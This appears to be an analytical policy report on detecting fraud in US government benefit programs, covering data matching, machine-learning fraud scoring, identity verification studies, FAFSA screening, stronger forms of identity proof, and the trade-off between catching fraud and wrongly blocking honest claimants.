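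The best-documented result comes from death records. Until December 2023, Do Not Pay had only the public version of the Social Security Administration's death file, which leaves out deaths reported by states. Congress then gave it the full file for a three-year trial. According to GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026), Treasury estimated that the full file helped it prevent, identify or recover $113.5 million in improper payments in the first year, for a net benefit of nearly $109 million after $4.6 million in costs. Death matches rose by 174 percent.

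The $109 million is Treasury's own estimate, and it covers all improper payments, including money sent to a widow who hadn't yet reported her husband's death. The cost figure also favors the program, because Treasury reimbursed the Social Security Administration for only $4.1 million of the $23.8 million it paid states for death records in 2024. Even if Treasury had paid the full $23.8 million, the benefits would have been more than four times the costs.

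After the states' shared data hub for unemployment insurance connected to Do Not Pay, the number of matches to death records that states obtained through it rose sevenfold. The Department of Labor has not estimated how much money this saved. Criminals can respond by using living people's details, which also cost only a few dollars.

Treasury now screens its own payments against the same file. In fiscal 2026 it checked more than 1.1 billion payments worth about $3.7 trillion and returned about 13,500, worth $175 million, or roughly one in 81,000. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals* explains that returned payments go back to the agency for review, so the final saving could be smaller if some payees are alive.

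In fiscal 2025, PARIS, a system that compares public benefit rolls across states, identified about $1.3 billion in improper payments to people enrolled in more than one state, according to a Treasury official's testimony (Miskell, 2026, *Statement of Renata Miskell*). Some of these people had probably moved and failed to cancel their old benefits. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites a Treasury total of $11.7 billion in potential improper payments that Do Not Pay as a whole prevented, detected or recovered that year. That is about 6 percent of the $186 billion that agencies estimated they paid improperly.

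Death records can't raise that share much. In the Congressional Research Service's breakdown, agencies attributed about 20 times as much in overpayments to problems with identity data as to problems with death data, and about 45 times as much to problems with employment data. The dollar amounts are unreliable because the entries in the table, which is for fiscal 2024, add up to nearly four times all the improper payments reported that year. The table may cover several years or count some money more than once. Still, the ranking suggests that Treasury began with the match that was easiest to make and among the smallest in overpayments.

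### Learned scoring and PRAC's engine

A trained model can pick out combinations of details that no rule mentions, whereas data matching finds only what someone has thought to look up. Thomas told Congress that the Small Business Administration began using such a model in November 2020 to rate applications for loan forgiveness by fraud risk and to clear batches of flagged loans that it considered low risk. Clearing loans in batches saves reviewers' time, but any fraudulent loan the model rates as low risk goes through without further examination.

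Treasury reports the largest savings from machine learning. Miskell credits machine learning with helping to prevent and recover over $1.9 billion in check fraud in fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined. She doesn't separate the amount recovered from the amount prevented, which depends on an estimate of what thieves would otherwise have taken. The figure is also weak evidence about false claims, because Treasury wrote the real check and knows the correct payee and amount, while a benefits agency has no such original to compare an applicant with.

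PRAC's Fraud Prevention Engine is closer to what a benefits agency needs. Its developers trained it on about 5 million applications for COVID-19 disaster loans. It combines unsupervised models, supervised models that look for similarities to known pandemic fraud, and fixed rules, such as a flag for invalid Social Security numbers. It classifies each application as having no issue, an irregularity such as an invalid identifier, or signs of a fraud scheme. PRAC and the program's inspector general would examine the last group.

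The engine can review about 20,000 applications a second, so it could score all 5 million in just over four minutes, but people would need far longer to review the ones it flagged. Suppose 10 percent of the applications were false, and the engine caught 60 percent of those and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 300,000 false applications and 225,000 honest ones. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take about 130 people a full year.

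In his Senate testimony, Dieffenbach estimates that if the engine had existed in March 2020, it would have flagged "potentially tens of billions of dollars" in payments for further scrutiny. A month earlier, according to Federal News Network, he told the House it would have flagged "at least tens of billions" in fraudulent claims. The Senate version is easier to defend because flagged payments include legitimate ones. The amount flagged also doesn't measure accuracy, since a rule that flagged every application would have flagged even more money. Dieffenbach gives no recall, precision or false positive rate, and he describes the engine as a proof of concept.

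The estimate also relies on hindsight, because the supervised models learned from fraud that investigators uncovered during and after the pandemic, and nobody had those cases in March 2020. A fairer test would train the engine only on applications from the program's first weeks and score the later ones. Even that would test it on criminals who had no generative AI and often reused accounts and addresses. An engine trained on pandemic applications could have much lower recall on claims from criminals who vary every detail.

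Some parts of the engine should stay useful longer than others. An invalid Social Security number stays invalid, and the engine can look for shared bank accounts without knowing what the rest of the claim looks like. PRAC also holds over 15 million potentially compromised identifiers from pandemic fraud, such as email addresses, bank accounts and Social Security numbers. These help if criminals reuse them. But many of the Social Security numbers belong to victims of identity theft, so an agency that used the list as a blacklist would punish those victims.

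The evidence does show that software is fast enough to check applications before an agency pays, even in an emergency. In the Paycheck Protection Program's first 14 days, lenders made about 1.7 million loans, which the engine could have scored in under two minutes. PRAC intends to track and share statistics on the engine's results once agencies use it. Those statistics should be much better evidence about new fraud than the retrospective estimate is, especially if inspectors also audit a sample of the applications that the engine passes.

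### Generative AI for defenders

A large language model can extract an employer's name, a wage and a date from a scanned pay stub, and the agency can then compare them with wage records or other claims. This may be more useful than asking the model whether the document looks genuine. General-purpose models have done badly at that task with ID cards. PRAC is building software to find anomalies in applicants' supporting documents, but Dieffenbach does not report any results or say whether the software uses generative AI.

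Models could also summarize flagged claims. If a review takes 30 minutes and a summary saves 10, the same staff can review 50 percent more claims. The gain is smaller if reviewers check the summary against the file, as they should before denying anyone benefits.

Agencies have been slower than companies to try generative AI against fraud. Thomas says private companies are exploring it, but officials at five federal agencies told GAO that strict data security rules might prevent research on it in some areas of their work. One concern is that a model could reveal sensitive information from its training data. Thomas gives no measurements of how well generative AI performs on benefit claims, so its value to reviewers is plausible but unproven.

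#### Synthetic training data

Another possible use is generating artificial claims to train detectors, so agencies don't have to share real people's records. In *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, Sajja (2026) tested whether such data keep the patterns that reveal fraud by training four generators on real online purchases and comparing their output with the originals.

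She divided each generator's error by the difference between two random halves of the real data. A score of 1 means the synthetic data are as close to the real data as the two halves are to each other, and a score of 30 means the gap is 30 times larger. One set of scores covers the timing of an account's purchases and how often fraudulent cards trigger common rules, such as a limit on purchases per hour. A second set, based on a different collection of purchases, covers how many users share a device or internet address.

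| Training data | AUC of a detector trained on it | Timing and rule patterns | Shared devices and addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real purchases | 0.903 | 1 | 1 |
| TVAE | 0.806 | 24.4 | 89.3 |
| CTGAN | 0.798 | 32.2 | 99.7 |
| TabularARGN | 0.681 | 36.3 | 17.2 |
| GaussianCopula | 0.523 | 39.0 | 81.6 |

AUC, the usual test, would be a poor guide for an agency choosing among these generators, because CTGAN has the second-best AUC but the worst score on shared devices. All four generate each row independently, so although they can learn how common each kind of purchase is, they can't make 12 rows belong to one gang.

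The scores exaggerate the problem somewhat, because two halves of a large data set are nearly identical, so even a modest gap is many times larger than the difference between them. Still, the share of fraudulent cards that triggered a rule differed by an average of 22 to 25 percentage points between real and synthetic data. An agency that set its thresholds using the synthetic data would get them wrong.

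Sajja's method also made bad timing scores very likely. The generators did not produce account numbers, so she grouped their rows into accounts at random, which would break up any burst of activity. She regards this as generous to the generators because it gives the synthetic accounts realistic sizes. Her data also cover online purchases rather than benefits claims. A program that generated the gangs first and then their claims might do better, but it would contain only the kinds of gang its designers had thought of, so it couldn't prepare a detector for new ones.

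### What slows agencies down

For years, the paperwork that privacy law requires for sharing records about individuals kept most federal programs out of Do Not Pay. In fiscal 2024, only 4 percent had completed the legal steps to use all its databases. Adding a database could take a year or more. After a March 2025 executive order, the White House budget office simplified the process, and Treasury reported that 99 percent of programs had access in fiscal 2026. The number of records it screened rose from 641 million to 2.3 billion in a year.

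This is good evidence that agencies can remove some barriers quickly when the government makes it a priority. But access doesn't guarantee that a program uses the data well. The Congressional Research Service found that some agencies didn't use Do Not Pay, and that some that did said it was ineffective for them. In August 2025 the budget office itself wrote that the system "has failed as a tool for comprehensive screening".

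The *Ending Improper Payments to Deceased People Act* (2026), which became law on February 10, makes Treasury's access to death records permanent. This resolved the most urgent legal problem, since the trial was due to expire in December 2026. States still own the records, and the Social Security Administration has to keep buying them under contracts that run until December 2028 at the latest. GAO found that the administration had agreed on prices without finding out the states' costs, so it doesn't know whether it pays too much or too little.

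Treasury still wants new laws on access to tax records, the national directory of new hires and the identifying details in credit files. Under Miskell's proposal, a check of tax data would return only yes or no answers, such as whether someone's income was below a certain amount. PRAC's check of Social Security numbers worked this way. A program can learn that a number doesn't match a name without seeing the person's file, which limits the harm if someone misuses the system. Other privacy objections concern what happens to people whom a match wrongly flags.

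Law is only part of the explanation. For fiscal years 2021 to 2024, agencies attributed $765.8 billion in overpayments to problems with data. About 73 percent of this came from failing to check data that was available to them. Changing the law won't fix that unless agencies also build the check into their payment process.

Fragmentation makes these patterns harder to find, as it did when criminals moved from state to state during the pandemic. Many federal programs rely on states, contractors and local organizations to deliver benefits. Citizens Against Government Waste reports that in GAO's review of 20 such programs, only five had documented evidence that officials had identified fraud risks and assessed their likelihood.

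Britain has fewer of these gaps. A single national department pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and calculates payments from the wages employers report to the tax authority every payday. American employers report wages to their states quarterly. Britain's National Fraud Initiative has also matched records from councils, pension funds and other public bodies since 1996. Still, a gang of five took more than £50 million in Universal Credit between 2016 and 2021 through thousands of false claims backed by forged documents. The department estimated that it overpaid roughly a tenth of the benefit in the year to March 2025, partly because claimants understated savings and self-employed income, which payroll records don't contain. That rate isn't comparable with the rate for American unemployment insurance, which has different rules, but it suggests that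 central records help much more against lies about wages than against lies about things nobody else reports.

Poor data can also make a good model useless. Thomas warns that if past cases are mislabeled, staff may spend more time correcting the model's mistakes than the model saves them. Undetected fraud already puts wrong labels in training data, and criminals could also tamper with that data.

Finally, agencies need people who can build these systems and investigate what they find. PRAC has 28 federal employees, a team of contractors and a budget of about $18.5 million a year. Thomas reports that federal pay for digital staff is uncompetitive and that many candidates won't put up with the long hiring process. Fraud can also overwhelm investigators within weeks: the Small Business Administration's inspector general received fewer than 1,000 hotline complaints a year before March 2020 and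 about 6,000 a week soon afterward. PRAC built a risk model to help investigators choose which to pursue. In 2022 GAO recommended a permanent analytics center for the whole government. Congress has instead extended PRAC until September 2034 and added the programs funded by a 2025 spending law to its oversight, which still doesn't cover many ordinary benefits programs.

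## What identity verification has stopped, and stronger forms of proof

Comparing claims works best against criminals who file many of them. An impostor's single, careful claim may have no details in common with other claims, so the agency has to rely on its identity check. Most of the states that answered Evermore and Parker's survey now verify identity as a core part of the claims process, either for everyone or only for claimants who look risky. State officials believe this has greatly reduced payments to identity thieves, although better detection has uncovered more fraud without reducing the number of attempts. Measuring how much money the checks save requires comparing states that had them with states that did not.

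### The debit-card study

*Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* (Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison using 35 million transactions on about 84,000 debit cards that received unemployment benefits between January 2019 and September 2021. About a third of benefits nationwide go to such cards. During those years many states hired companies such as ID.me to verify claimants, typically from photos of an identity document and the claimant's face.

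The four economists could not tell which cardholders were thieves, so they grouped the cards by behavior using k-means clustering. The researcher chooses the features and the number of groups. An algorithm then picks a central point for each group, assigns each card to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its cards, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The method needs no list of confirmed frauds, so it avoids a bias toward the kinds of fraud that agencies already catch.

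The economists first separated the 19,700 cards that had received unusually large benefits. They labeled these cards suspicious if the owners withdrew most of the money as cash, which is hard to trace or recover, and then split the suspicious cards by how quickly the owners withdrew it. Two smaller groups covered people who also received wages and people who spent heavily on things like restaurants, alcohol and gambling. All other cards, including about half of the high-benefit ones, went into a control group.

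| Group | Benefits per month | Share of spending taken as cash | Average time from payment to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious, fast | $2,464 | 61% | 14 hours |
| Suspicious, slow | $2,378 | 55% | 51 hours |
| Also receiving wages | $1,128 | 8% | 197 hours |
| High discretionary spending | $1,437 | 3% | 193 hours |
| Control | $1,297 | 18% | 241 hours |

One suspicious card received more than $20,000 in one day, and its owner withdrew over 80 percent of it in cash. The labels also fit what auditors know about the fraud. In four states where the economists could separate the programs, suspicious cards received 20 percent of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) money and 13.3 percent of the money from other programs. Suspicious cards were also more common in cities with more reports of identity theft.

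The economists then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in states that adopted a policy with the change over the same months in states that had not. Of the 41 states they analyzed, 23 adopted identity verification, starting with Georgia and Indiana in September 2020 and ending with Delaware in June 2021. For each group of cards they estimated

y = β(Treated × Post) + γ(PUA ended) + αₛ + αₜ + ε

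Here y is the logarithm of the benefits a state paid to the group in a month. The model controls for each state's fixed characteristics (αₛ), nationwide changes over time (αₜ), and states' early exit from the PUA program (γ). The coefficient β is the effect of verification, measured over the six months before and after a state adopted it.

For suspicious cards β was −0.312, a fall of 27 percent. The number of suspicious cards receiving benefits fell by 20 percent. Payments showed no decline before the states acted, dropped immediately afterward, and were down by as much as 40 percent in later months as states brought more claimants under the checks. The study's standard errors imply roughly these ranges:

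| Group | Change in benefits paid | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | −27% | −42% to −7% |
| Also receiving wages | −11% | −40% to +32% |
| High discretionary spending | +2% | −31% to +50% |
| Control | +5% | −27% to +50% |

Khetan and colleagues conclude that verification left other recipients largely unaffected. Their best estimate supports this, but the interval for the control group is wide enough to include a fall as large as the one for suspicious cards. The study is therefore much better evidence that verification reduced suspicious payments than that it left honest recipients unaffected.

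#### The $32.7 billion and $9 billion estimates

Suspicious cards received 11.3 percent of the benefits in the sample. Khetan and colleagues applied that share to the $289.7 billion that states paid through the ordinary program and PUA, and estimated that $32.7 billion went to suspicious recipients. GAO's estimate of $100 billion to $135 billion is much higher mainly because it also covers the weekly federal supplements and other emergency programs. The 11.3 percent share is at the lower end of GAO's range of 11 to 15 percent of spending.

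The economists also estimate that verification could have saved $9 billion if every state had used it from March 2020. This includes $1.8 billion that the adopting states saved. Those states could have saved another $2.4 billion by starting in March 2020, and the remaining states could have saved $4.8 billion. ID.me's contracts with the states came to less than $60 million. The economists value claimants' time at $187.5 million, assuming 15 minutes for each of 30 million applications at $25 an hour. That leaves out the harm to honest people who waited weeks or never got through.

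Both dollar estimates assume that people who receive benefits on debit cards are like everyone else. Khetan and colleagues call this a strong assumption. Thieves may prefer cards to bank deposits, or they may avoid cards, and the data can't show which.

#### What "suspicious" leaves out

The label comes only from how people received and spent money. Someone without a bank account who spends eight months out of work and pays rent in cash could end up in the suspicious group. If that person failed the identity check, the study would count the lost benefits as fraud prevented. This is plausible because people without bank accounts may also be more likely to lack a good phone or a current license. Comparison with the control group wouldn't reveal this mistake, since its members use much less cash. A thief who moved the money by bank transfer could also end up among the controls.

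Verification may also have changed how people used their cards, and so which group the economists put each card in. The economists sorted the cards again using only transactions from before each state adopted verification, and the result held.

Fraud that moved between states is harder to rule out. Suppose thieves take $100 million from each of two states, and one introduces identity verification. If thefts there fall to $85 million and rise to $116 million in the other, comparing the states suggests a 27 percent reduction, even though together they lose slightly more than before. State officials told USDR that criminals did move between states. The $9 billion estimate could therefore be too high or too low. If every state had verified identity, thieves would have had no easier state to target, but more reason to learn how to beat the check.

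The data end in September 2021, when a thief who wanted to pass a face check usually had to use a mask, an accomplice or a forged card. The 27 percent mostly reflects criminals who had stolen personal details but no convincing face to match. Those criminals still exist, so verification probably still stops many of them, but that figure may now be lower. The study would be hard to repeat today because most states now verify identity, leaving few for comparison. Researchers could instead compare states that adopt a stronger check at different times.

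### Why Arizona's 99 percent is not a count of fraud stopped

Arizona reported a far larger effect. It received 570,400 new PUA claims in the week ending October 10, 2020, according to Axios' *America's pandemic of unemployment fraud* (2021). A month later, after hiring ID.me to check new applicants, it received 6,700, or 99 percent fewer. In December the state extended the check to people already claiming PUA, and their number fell from 268,556 to 85,174 within a week. When the state added the check to the ordinary program in February, new claims there fell by 96 percent. Florida's new claims fell by 91 percent when it introduced fraud controls.

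Most of Arizona's claims must have been false. The state had roughly 3.5 million workers, so 570,400 genuine new claims in one week would have meant about one in six had just lost work and applied. But the drop in claims, like those behind ID.me's $400 billion estimate, measures attempts rather than payments. Software can file many claims under one stolen identity, and Arizona would have rejected or held some of them anyway. If each of the 563,700 missing claims had paid the benefit program's average of $232 a week for ten weeks, the state would have saved $1.3 billion on one week's applications. Repeating this calculation for every week that autumn would credit ID.me with saving billions that Arizona would probably never have paid.

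Axios reports that false claims surge when a gang finds a way into one state's system, so a comparison that starts in the peak week of a surge will show a large fall even if the gang leaves for reasons unrelated to identity verification.

In Colorado, ID.me had verified only 268,060 of the 2.1 million claims the state sent it (12.7 percent), but the rest were not necessarily false. The fall in Arizona's continuing claims comes closer to measuring money, because those people were already in the system, but the claims that stopped were not necessarily false either.

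Khetan and colleagues found no decline in total unemployment payments after states adopted identity verification. If 27 percent of the money going to suspicious cards stopped, and those cards received about 13 percent of all benefits, the total would fall by only 3 or 4 percent, which is hard to notice when unemployment is also changing. If nine-tenths of the claims that states were paying had been false, total payments would have fallen sharply.

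### Screening student aid

The US Education Department began requiring colleges to verify certain first-time aid applicants in the summer of 2025. By December it claimed to have prevented more than $1 billion in fraud. In April 2026 it also began scoring every applicant for fraud risk as they complete the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA). Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) describes four outcomes of this scoring.

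| Risk level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Low | The form goes through |
| Moderate | The form goes through with a warning to the colleges |
| High | The applicant has to show a government ID and take a live picture on a phone or tablet |
| Highest | The department rejects the form without offering the camera check |

The department also rejects the form of a high-risk applicant who fails or abandons the camera check. A rejected applicant can still ask a college to verify them in person or by video call, and the college can then override the rejection.

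The design spares most students any extra work, but the camera check can only stop people the scoring model sends to it, so criminals who learn to look low-risk never have to forge an ID or a face. Suppose the model puts 70 of every 100 false applications in the two highest risk levels, and the checks there stop 63 of them. The other 37 get through, and 30 would get through even if the checks were perfect.

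There are other ways around the screening. According to Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026), if the system is down, forms go through with a note to the colleges, which do not have to act on it. The department checks only the student's identity, not that of a parent who fills in part of the form. Its inspector general's February 2026 fraud advisory, *Potential Fraud Involving FAFSA from Dependent Students with Unusual Parent Data*, covers a related weakness. But colleges have a strong reason to be careful, because they must return the aid if a student turns out to be ineligible, even if nothing looked wrong when they paid it.

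A bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2026, by 249 votes to 172, would go further. Blake reports that it would require colleges to verify every flagged applicant in person or over live video before paying any aid, so an automated camera check would no longer be enough. A live interviewer can ask unexpected questions, but face-swapping software also works on live video.

#### How much the screening has saved

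The claimed savings have grown quickly. At a July 2026 summit, Under Secretary Nicholas Kent put the total at more than $2 billion. Gimborys's *ED's recent efforts prevent $212M in student aid fraud* attributes $212 million of this to the new screening, from more than 53,000 rejected applications. Congressional Digest's *Student Financial Aid* (2026) puts federal aid at $131.1 billion for 10.5 million students in fiscal 2025. A billion dollars is 0.8 percent of that, so the claims aren't implausibly large.

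These savings figures are probably too large, though, because not every rejected application would have led to a payment. The $212 million works out at $4,000 for each of the 53,000 applications. Gimborys, who works for the community colleges' national association, notes that the $2 billion includes applicants whom colleges would have caught themselves. The FBI's figures on ghost students, which ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026) also reports, work out at $157 for each fraudulent account. At that rate, 53,000 accounts would have taken about $8 million. That is probably too low, since some accounts never got as far as a completed application, and the true saving lies between $8 million and $212 million.

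The U.S. Department of Education claims in *Victories for American Taxpayers* that it prevented $171 million of fraud in California alone. California's community colleges lost about $10 million in federal money to fraud in 2024, before the new checks. The figures don't cover the same colleges, but the seventeenfold difference suggests that the department is counting much money that criminals would never have received.

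The department has also given inconsistent figures for one of its controls. In April it said that data sharing with the Social Security Administration had saved more than $30 million. In July Kent put the savings at $1 billion, half of the total, according to Carrasco's *ED Hosts Summit Focused on Combatting Fraud in Student Aid Programs*. Neither account includes the method used to calculate the savings.

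The totals may be larger because the department counts flagged forms as fraud. It flagged about 300,000 forms when it screened those submitted before the new system started. At $4,000 each, they would be worth $1.2 billion, which is consistent with Kent's figure of more than $1 billion in fraudulent applications for that year. This is only a guess, but the department could settle it by publishing how many flagged students later proved who they were. The head of the FAFSA program told the summit that his office was "comfortable" with the rate at which colleges override rejections, but gave no number.

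### What NIST added in 2025

A camera check protects an agency only if the picture comes from a camera. NIST's July 2025 guidelines, the source of the assurance levels, added controls against injection attacks and forged media, which the 2017 edition had not covered. A service that collects images or video remotely now has to take technical steps to confirm that a real sensor is producing them during the session. It can look for virtual cameras or for software that imitates a phone. It also has to analyze the images or video for signs of editing or generation.

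Checking the source of a picture doesn't depend on how realistic it is, so it should keep working as image generators improve, until attackers find another way to feed in a file. Analyzing the picture itself requires constant updates. Trials of virtual-camera and deepfake detectors showed that neither control is reliable alone.

The Login.gov accounts flagged in April 2025 had passed identity verification before NIST published these guidelines, so they are evidence about the older controls. The guidelines bind only federal agencies, but states benefit if they use a federal service or write the same requirements into their contracts.

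### Proof that does not rest on how an image looks

An agency can also ask for evidence that image generators can't produce. Each kind stops some attacks and leaves others open.

| Proof | Forged license with the thief's own photo | Face swap of the victim | Stolen passport or unlocked phone | Willing accomplice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-read passport with a selfie | Stops it | Stops it unless the thief has the passport | Depends on the face check | No protection |
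| Digital license | Stops it | Depends on how the state enrolled the phone | Little protection | No protection |
| Issuer confirms the details | No protection if the details are real | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Issuer compares the face | Stops it | Depends on the face check | Depends on the face check | No protection |
| In-person check | Depends on the clerk | Stops it | Depends on the clerk | No protection |
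| Account-ownership check | Stops it unless the thief has an account in the victim's name | Same | Same | No protection |

#### Chip-read passports

Modern passports contain a chip that a phone can read when held against it. The chip stores the holder's name, birth date and photo, along with a digital signature, a code that the issuing government calculates from those details with a secret key. Anyone can use the government's public key to check that the signature matches the details. If a forger changes one letter or replaces the photo, the signature no longer matches. The check therefore catches a swapped photo alongside true details, the forgery that card detectors handled worst on licenses.

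The agency then compares a selfie with the signed photo. A thief could still try a face swap, but he would need the victim's passport, not just personal details bought for a few dollars. Some passport chips also hold a secret that a thief can't copy, so a reader can recognize a cloned chip. A thief who has read a chip without such a secret could clone it. The signature proves only that the government issued the passport, so somebody who used a false birth certificate to get a real passport would pass.

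The main limit of passport-chip checks is coverage. Roughly half of Americans have a valid passport, and the share is lower among people with low incomes, who are more likely to need benefits. Applicants also need a phone that can read the chip.

#### Digital driver's licenses

A digital license works on the same principle. The state signs the holder's details and ties them to a secret key inside the person's phone. When an agency asks for the license, the phone uses that key to answer a fresh challenge, so a screenshot or a copied file won't work. The holder can also share only the details the agency needs, which protects privacy better than a photo of the whole card.

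A license is still vulnerable to fraud when it is added to a phone. States often let people enroll from home by scanning the plastic card and taking a selfie, so a thief who beats that step has a valid credential from then on. This moves the forged-image problem from the benefits agency to the motor vehicle department, which is still an improvement because the department can compare the selfie with its own photo of the driver and tell the real owner that someone has enrolled a new phone. A thief who steals a phone and knows its passcode may also be able to use the license on it.

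By the end of 2025 about 20 states offered digital licenses, and most drivers in those states had not signed up. No benefits agency could require one yet.

#### Confirmation from the issuing authority

An agency can also ask the authority that issued a document whether it is genuine. Motor vehicle departments already confirm the text on a license, but this check can't detect a forgery in which only the photo is false.

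Comparing the selfie with the photo in the department's own files would stop that forgery, because the thief can't change the file. Singapore's national login service similarly compares a person's face with government records. A convincing face swap of the victim might still pass, so the agency would also need to check that the picture came from a camera. This method covers more people than any other remote one, because about nine in ten American adults have a driver's license and wouldn't need a new document. The obstacles are legal and political. Many people object to wider use of government photo files, and each state controls its own.

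#### In-person checks

An applicant at a counter can't feed a false video into the camera. He has to show his own face and hand over a physical card, which the clerk can tilt, feel and scan. A criminal overseas has to send somebody, who risks arrest. If the office takes a photo, the same helper can't easily return under 50 names.

Each person a gang tries to recruit might also report it. ABC News reports that one defendant in the ghost-student investigation, a Kenyan living in Nebraska, allegedly tried to recruit his roommate, who turned him in to the authorities. He has pleaded not guilty. The accusation doesn't involve an in-person identity check, but a gang that needed a new person for every few visits would run the same risk each time it recruited one. Even in person, a clerk may accept a good forged ID card, and no identity check will stop a real person who sells the use of his own name.

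Almost anyone can in principle use an in-person counter, but staffing one is expensive. If a state receives 20,000 claims a week and each visit takes ten minutes, it needs nearly 100 clerks working 35 hours a week. If claims rose tenfold in a recession, it would need almost 1,000, probably within weeks. Live video is the usual substitute. Blake Hall of ID.me told Axios in 2021 that each video session cost his company $7, while it earned 50 cents for each applicant verified automatically. About 14 percent of applicants needed a session. Video widens access, but the applicant controls the camera again, which removes the counter's main advantage.

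#### Account-ownership checks

The last form of proof is that the claimant owns the bank account receiving the payment. The agency sends the claimant's name, Social Security number and account number to a service that holds bank records, and the service reports whether the account belongs to that person. This check catches impostors. It also catches people who take over a legitimate claim and change the bank details, which an identity check at the start of the claim can't do.

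A thief can respond by opening an account in the victim's name at an online bank, but he then has to pass both the agency's identity check and the bank's. If he would pass the agency's 3 percent of the time and the bank's 10 percent of the time, his chance of passing both is 0.3 percent, or higher if the same forgery tends to fool both. The bank also has its own reasons to look for fraud, and may hold a large first deposit.

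The check can't cover everyone. Khetan and colleagues note that about a quarter of unemployment claimants in Michigan chose to receive benefits on debit cards. When a state sends a claimant a new card, there is no existing account to check, so the protection depends on whether the card goes to the right address. A strict match may also fail for married people who share an account or have changed their name. Checking the account a day after paying is too late, because the fast suspicious cards in the debit-card study lost their cash within 14 hours on average.

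### When the thief chooses the route

None of these methods works for every claimant, so an agency has to offer alternatives, and impostors will pick the easiest. Suppose half of honest claimants use a passport chip, which lets 0.1 percent of impostors through, and the other half photograph a license, which lets 3 percent through. Impostors will all photograph a license, so 3 percent of them will pass, rather than the 1.55 percent average of the two methods. In this example, the passport chip makes honest claims easier to trust but doesn't reduce fraud.

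The agency can take away some of that choice by asking the issuer whether the person named on a claim has a passport or a digital license. If so, it can refuse the license photo and require either that credential or a visit to a counter. Thieves would claim to have lost the document, so anyone who reports losing it should also have to visit a counter. If 60 percent of adults had at least one of the two credentials, a thief who bought 100 random identities could use the easier license-photo route for only about 40 of them. Thieves who could find out who had neither credential would concentrate on those people. They are probably poorer and older than average, and they are the claimants who most need an easy route.

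## Honest claimants who are wrongly blocked

A fraud check that stops impostors also stops some honest claimants. If an agency pays those people late or never, the public can end up worse off even though criminals take less. The number of honest people stopped depends mostly on the check's accuracy, but their share of everyone it stops also depends on how common fraud is.

### Why a good detector can flag mostly honest people

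Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 2 percent are fraudulent. Its detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 3 percent, so it flags 18,000 of the 20,000 fraudulent claims and 29,400 of the 980,000 honest ones. Its precision is 38 percent, so about six in ten of the claims it flags are honest.

| Situation | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Precision |
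|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of claims fraudulent, recall 90% | 18,000 | 29,400 | 38% |
| 2% fraudulent, better forgeries cut recall to 60% | 12,000 | 29,400 | 29% |
| 40% fraudulent, recall 90% | 360,000 | 18,000 | 95% |

If better forgeries cut recall to 60 percent, the detector still flags 29,400 honest people but catches a third less fraud. The agency could flag more claims to bring recall back to 90 percent, but suppose this raises the false positive rate to 10 percent. The agency would then flag 98,000 honest people, and precision would drop to 16 percent. Better forgeries can therefore lead to more honest people being flagged even if criminals steal no more than before.

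When 40 percent of claims are fraudulent, as in an attack surge, the original detector is correct for 95 percent of the claims it flags. The agency can then reasonably hold every flagged claim until the claimant proves who they are. If it keeps that policy after the attack ends, most of the claims it holds will be from honest people.

Real fraud rates vary this widely. At the 31.4 percent that California's community colleges reported for their 2024 applications, the detector's precision would be 93 percent. Fraud normally makes up less than 1 percent of claims in the state's ordinary unemployment program, according to *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser. At 1 percent, precision would be 23 percent. One agency can face both high and low rates at once, because nearly all the unemployment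 fraud that California suspected during the pandemic was in temporary federal programs. A threshold that suited those programs would have been too strict for ordinary claims.

The right threshold also depends on the size of the payment. Let q be the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent, B the payment, and H the harm to an honest person whose claim the agency holds. Holding the claim is worthwhile if

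qB > (1 − q)H

which is the same as q > H / (B + H). If H is $500, the agency should hold a $10,000 claim whenever q is above 5 percent, but a $300 claim only when q is above about 63 percent. A detector with 38 percent precision is therefore good enough for the large benefit and not for the small one.

This formula assumes that the agency would otherwise have paid the fraudulent claim, but often another check would have stopped it. If only 2 percent of the 18,000 fraudulent claims would have got through, the detector prevents 360 payments of $10,000, which saves $3.6 million. Holding the 29,400 honest claims does $14.7 million of harm. The detector would therefore leave the public about $11 million worse off, even though the agency could truthfully announce that it had flagged $180 million in fraudulent claims.

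### California's suspended claims

In December 2020 California's unemployment agency, the Employment Development Department, hired a consultant to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million pandemic claims. The consultant flagged 1.1 million. The department stopped payment on all of them without warning and told the claimants to prove their identity through a new online service. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that more than half of the flagged claims, about 600,000, were legitimate, and that those claimants went several weeks without money.

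Many people lost their benefits on New Year's Eve, and the rush to verify caused more delay, according to ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*. News reports at the time, including one from Insurance Journal (2021), put the number of suspended claims at 1.4 million. The analyst later gave a lower figure, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

At most 45 percent of the flagged claims were fraudulent. The true share was probably lower, because some honest people never completed verification. Many had already used up their benefits, and others gave up after trying to send in documents. The consultant also flagged at least 6 percent of honest claims, twice the rate in the example above. The analyst's office doesn't say whether the consultant used fixed rules or a trained model.

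The office argues that the department should have given claimants 30 days' notice, but criminals would have kept collecting benefits during that time. If all 500,000 unverified claims were fraudulent and still paying $300 a week, four more weeks would have cost $600 million. At the same rate, three missed weeks would have cost the 600,000 honest claimants $540 million, at least until the department paid them back. A week's notice would have been a better compromise if the verification service could have handled the rush, and it would have cost no more than $150 million.

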